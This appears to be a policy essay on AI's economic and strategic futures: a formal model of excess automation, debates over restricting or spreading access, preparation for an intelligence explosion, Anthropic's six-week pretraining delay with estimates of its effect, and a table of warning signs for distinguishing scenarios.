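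*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives the best formal version. It explains why companies would keep cutting jobs even if they could see that it was hurting their own sales: each company keeps the whole saving from a job it automates but bears only part of the resulting loss of consumer spending.

In one illustrative example, a worker earns $100,000 and AI does the job for $30,000, which saves the company $70,000. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the old pay through a new job or benefits, so their income falls by $70,000. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35,000 in sales. If seven companies share those sales equally, the one that automates the job loses only $5,000. Later jobs are harder to automate than the first ones, so the company eventually stops automating.

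| Companies in the industry | Sales lost by the company that automates a job | Share of jobs automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35,000 | 35% |
| 2 | $17,500 | 52.5% |
| 7 | $5,000 | 65% |
| Very many | Almost nothing | 70% |

When 35% of jobs are automated, profits rise by $6,125 for each original job. The gain falls to $1,625 at 65% and to zero at 70%. Average income per original worker, including what displaced workers recover, is $75,500 at 35% and $54,500 at 65%. A monopolist handles this problem best because it bears all the lost sales itself. Competition makes the problem worse, although it limits the profits of AI's owners.

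These results come from a deliberately simple model in which wages are fixed, there is one industry, output does not grow, and owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax these assumptions in extensions and report that some excess automation remains. But excess automation is much milder than the collapse in the Citrini story, and economists have good reasons to doubt that it would lead to such a collapse.

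Prices would fall. In the basic model, companies produce as much as before and cut prices until everything sells. Their customers save the money that the companies lose, but the model's measures of loss leave this saving out. A worker who keeps a job at the same wage can buy more. Lower prices help people with debts much less, because a mortgage payment stays the same when groceries get cheaper. The Citrini story uses this well by having the trouble spread to America's $13 trillion of mortgages.

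Owners would also spend, invest or save their profits. Every dollar of sales is income for somebody, which counts against what CitriniResearch calls "Ghost GDP", output that never circulates through the real economy. If $100 billion moves from workers who spend 90% of it to owners who spend 40%, spending falls by $50 billion at first. If the owners use the remaining $60 billion to build data centres, it goes to electricians and engineers. If they save it and nobody wants to borrow it, demand does fall, and central banks have to cut interest rates to encourage borrowing.

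Governments could replace much of the lost spending. In the model, an equal payment to everyone supports demand but doesn't change companies' reasons to automate. Help aimed at displaced workers supports demand and also reduces excess automation. If these workers recovered 80% of their old pay instead of 30%, the seven companies would automate about 69% of jobs. The best level for their joint profits would be 60%, so the excess would shrink from 30 percentage points to 9. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer a tax on each automated job equal to the sales other companies lose because of it, which here is $30,000.

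*The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* objects that the Citrini story requires the economy to change 10 to 12 times faster than it ever has while every offsetting force fails at once. It is uncertain whether change could come that fast, but it is hard to believe that every offsetting force would fail. In 2020, for example, the US government began paying households within weeks of the first pandemic shutdowns. A slump is still possible if layoffs come quickly and politicians argue for a year about who should get help.

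In an ordinary AI bust, AI companies sell less than investors expected and cancel their chip orders, whereas in the Citrini story the economy slumps while they sell more than ever. A firm that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI, so its AI budget quadruples while its total costs fall. Taiwan and South Korea, which would be among the main victims of a bust, do very well, and India suffers because its customers no longer need its programmers. Emergency loans to lenders would help contain a bust, but the workers laid off in the Citrini story need income. That slump could still turn into a bust if businesses whose customers have become poorer eventually cut their AI budgets too.

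### Restricting AI or spreading it

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that many measures against AI's dangers either restrict or widen access to AI, and that each can make a different danger worse. Limiting the best models to governments and trusted companies makes misuse harder and may slow rivals' research, but it also gives a few people abilities that nobody else has. Publishing models widely weakens that advantage. It also gives more groups the means to do AI research and makes it harder for developers to recover their costs.

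Barak leans towards wide access and wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks. He expects AI to help computer security defenders more than attackers, particularly defenders such as hospitals and city halls that can't afford full-time security staff. He is less sure about biological weapons, where withholding AI advice could give people time to improve vaccines, protective equipment and the detection of new diseases. This case-by-case approach is sensible for misuse but is less suited to an intelligence explosion, because the general ability that makes a model useful to a hospital may also make it useful for AI research.

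If a government guaranteed AI companies' debts, it would make a bust less likely, but it would also keep compute growing and protect the biggest companies. A long pause in development could delay an intelligence explosion, but it could also cause a bust, because the companies have promised to buy equipment with revenue they expect from future models.

A slowdown doesn't have to concentrate power. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040 while spreading power across more companies and countries and requiring AI companies to be more open. But each extra company or country could break the agreement, so the plan needs very good ways to check what everyone is using their compute for.

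*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some safeguards must be in place before an explosion starts, because technology could speed up tenfold while people still think, meet and vote at their usual speed. The paper compares this to a century of ordinary technological change with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions also have fixed delays. In 2020 the American drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

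Aligned superintelligence, which does what people intend, might solve many problems, but an agreement to share power is only feasible before it exists. Every company and country has a reason to accept limits on the winner while nobody knows who will win, but the winner has no such reason afterwards. The paper therefore recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries now, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. It also suggests building AI tools for negotiation and advice, and removing rules that would stop governments from using them.

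This is a strong argument for starting early, even for someone who doubts an explosion will happen, because shared access and faster government would be useful anyway. It is a weaker argument for any particular safeguard. For example, data centres in ten countries would make it harder for one country to dominate, but they would also give ten governments a say in whether to pause.

### Anthropic's training delay

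On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its parameters from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities teams to safety-related projects.

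In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over how other companies behave but "also accelerates the field". He rejects stopping altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He calls six weeks very substantial when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

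The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The figure is so low because Anthropic has not delayed its research. Staff can keep improving algorithms, and the run that starts in January can use what they find.

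If the estimate is right, the delay shortens Anthropic's lead by less than Amodei implies. Its next product may arrive weeks late while its underlying research is set back only days. But the estimate doesn't measure whether Anthropic will get what it wanted from the delay. Six weeks of work by 100 people is more than eleven years of one person's time, and better security could matter a great deal if it stopped someone from stealing the model. The public can't yet tell how much the extra time will achieve.

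Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the delay is a real sacrifice. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one reader suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its compute for the next stage of the same models. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a deception. The transfer of staff also makes it more likely that the sacrifice is real.

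Anthropic's other commitment, an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, could have a larger effect if the company kept to it. Lifland estimates that waiting 14 days each time throughout an acceleration would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

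Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period for each new AI model would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new model, but it stays modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

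Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, no company can provide that much time alone. Anthropic's delay is more useful as practice and as a small test of how investors react. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This is mild evidence against the fear that any slowdown would start a bust, but investors might react very differently to a two-year pause.

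### Signs to watch

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) recommends that outside groups measure AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies divide their compute. The same event can fit more than one of the three scenarios, so financial and employment data would help to distinguish them.

| Observable sign | Scenario it fits | What would help to tell them apart |
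|---|---|---|
| AI revenue stops growing while debt payments rise | Economic disappointment | Whether sales recover after a new model |
| Cloud companies cancel chip and data centre orders | Economic disappointment, or a deliberate slowdown | Whether all AI developers have agreed to limits |
| Smaller AI companies close or sell to larger ones | Economic disappointment and concentrated control | Whether prices rise afterwards |
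| The price of a given level of AI ability falls faster | Economic disappointment or an intelligence explosion | Whether profits fall too, and whether the best models also improve faster |
| Office jobs disappear while AI revenue rises | Concentrated control, or a slump caused by AI's success | Whether total consumer spending falls |
| Capital's share of income rises and share ownership stays narrow | Concentrated control | Whether public funds or taxes spread the income |
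| A company moves compute from customers to research | Economic disappointment or an intelligence explosion | Whether customers left or the company turned them away |
| A company keeps its best model for itself for months | Concentrated control, an intelligence explosion or a safety delay | Whether it uses the model for its own research, and whether outsiders can inspect it |
| The leader's advantage over rivals keeps widening | Concentrated control and an intelligence explosion | Whether the leader simply bought more compute |
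| The compute needed for a fixed ability halves in less and less time, with no faster growth in staff or research compute | Intelligence explosion | Whether the pattern lasts through several generations of models |
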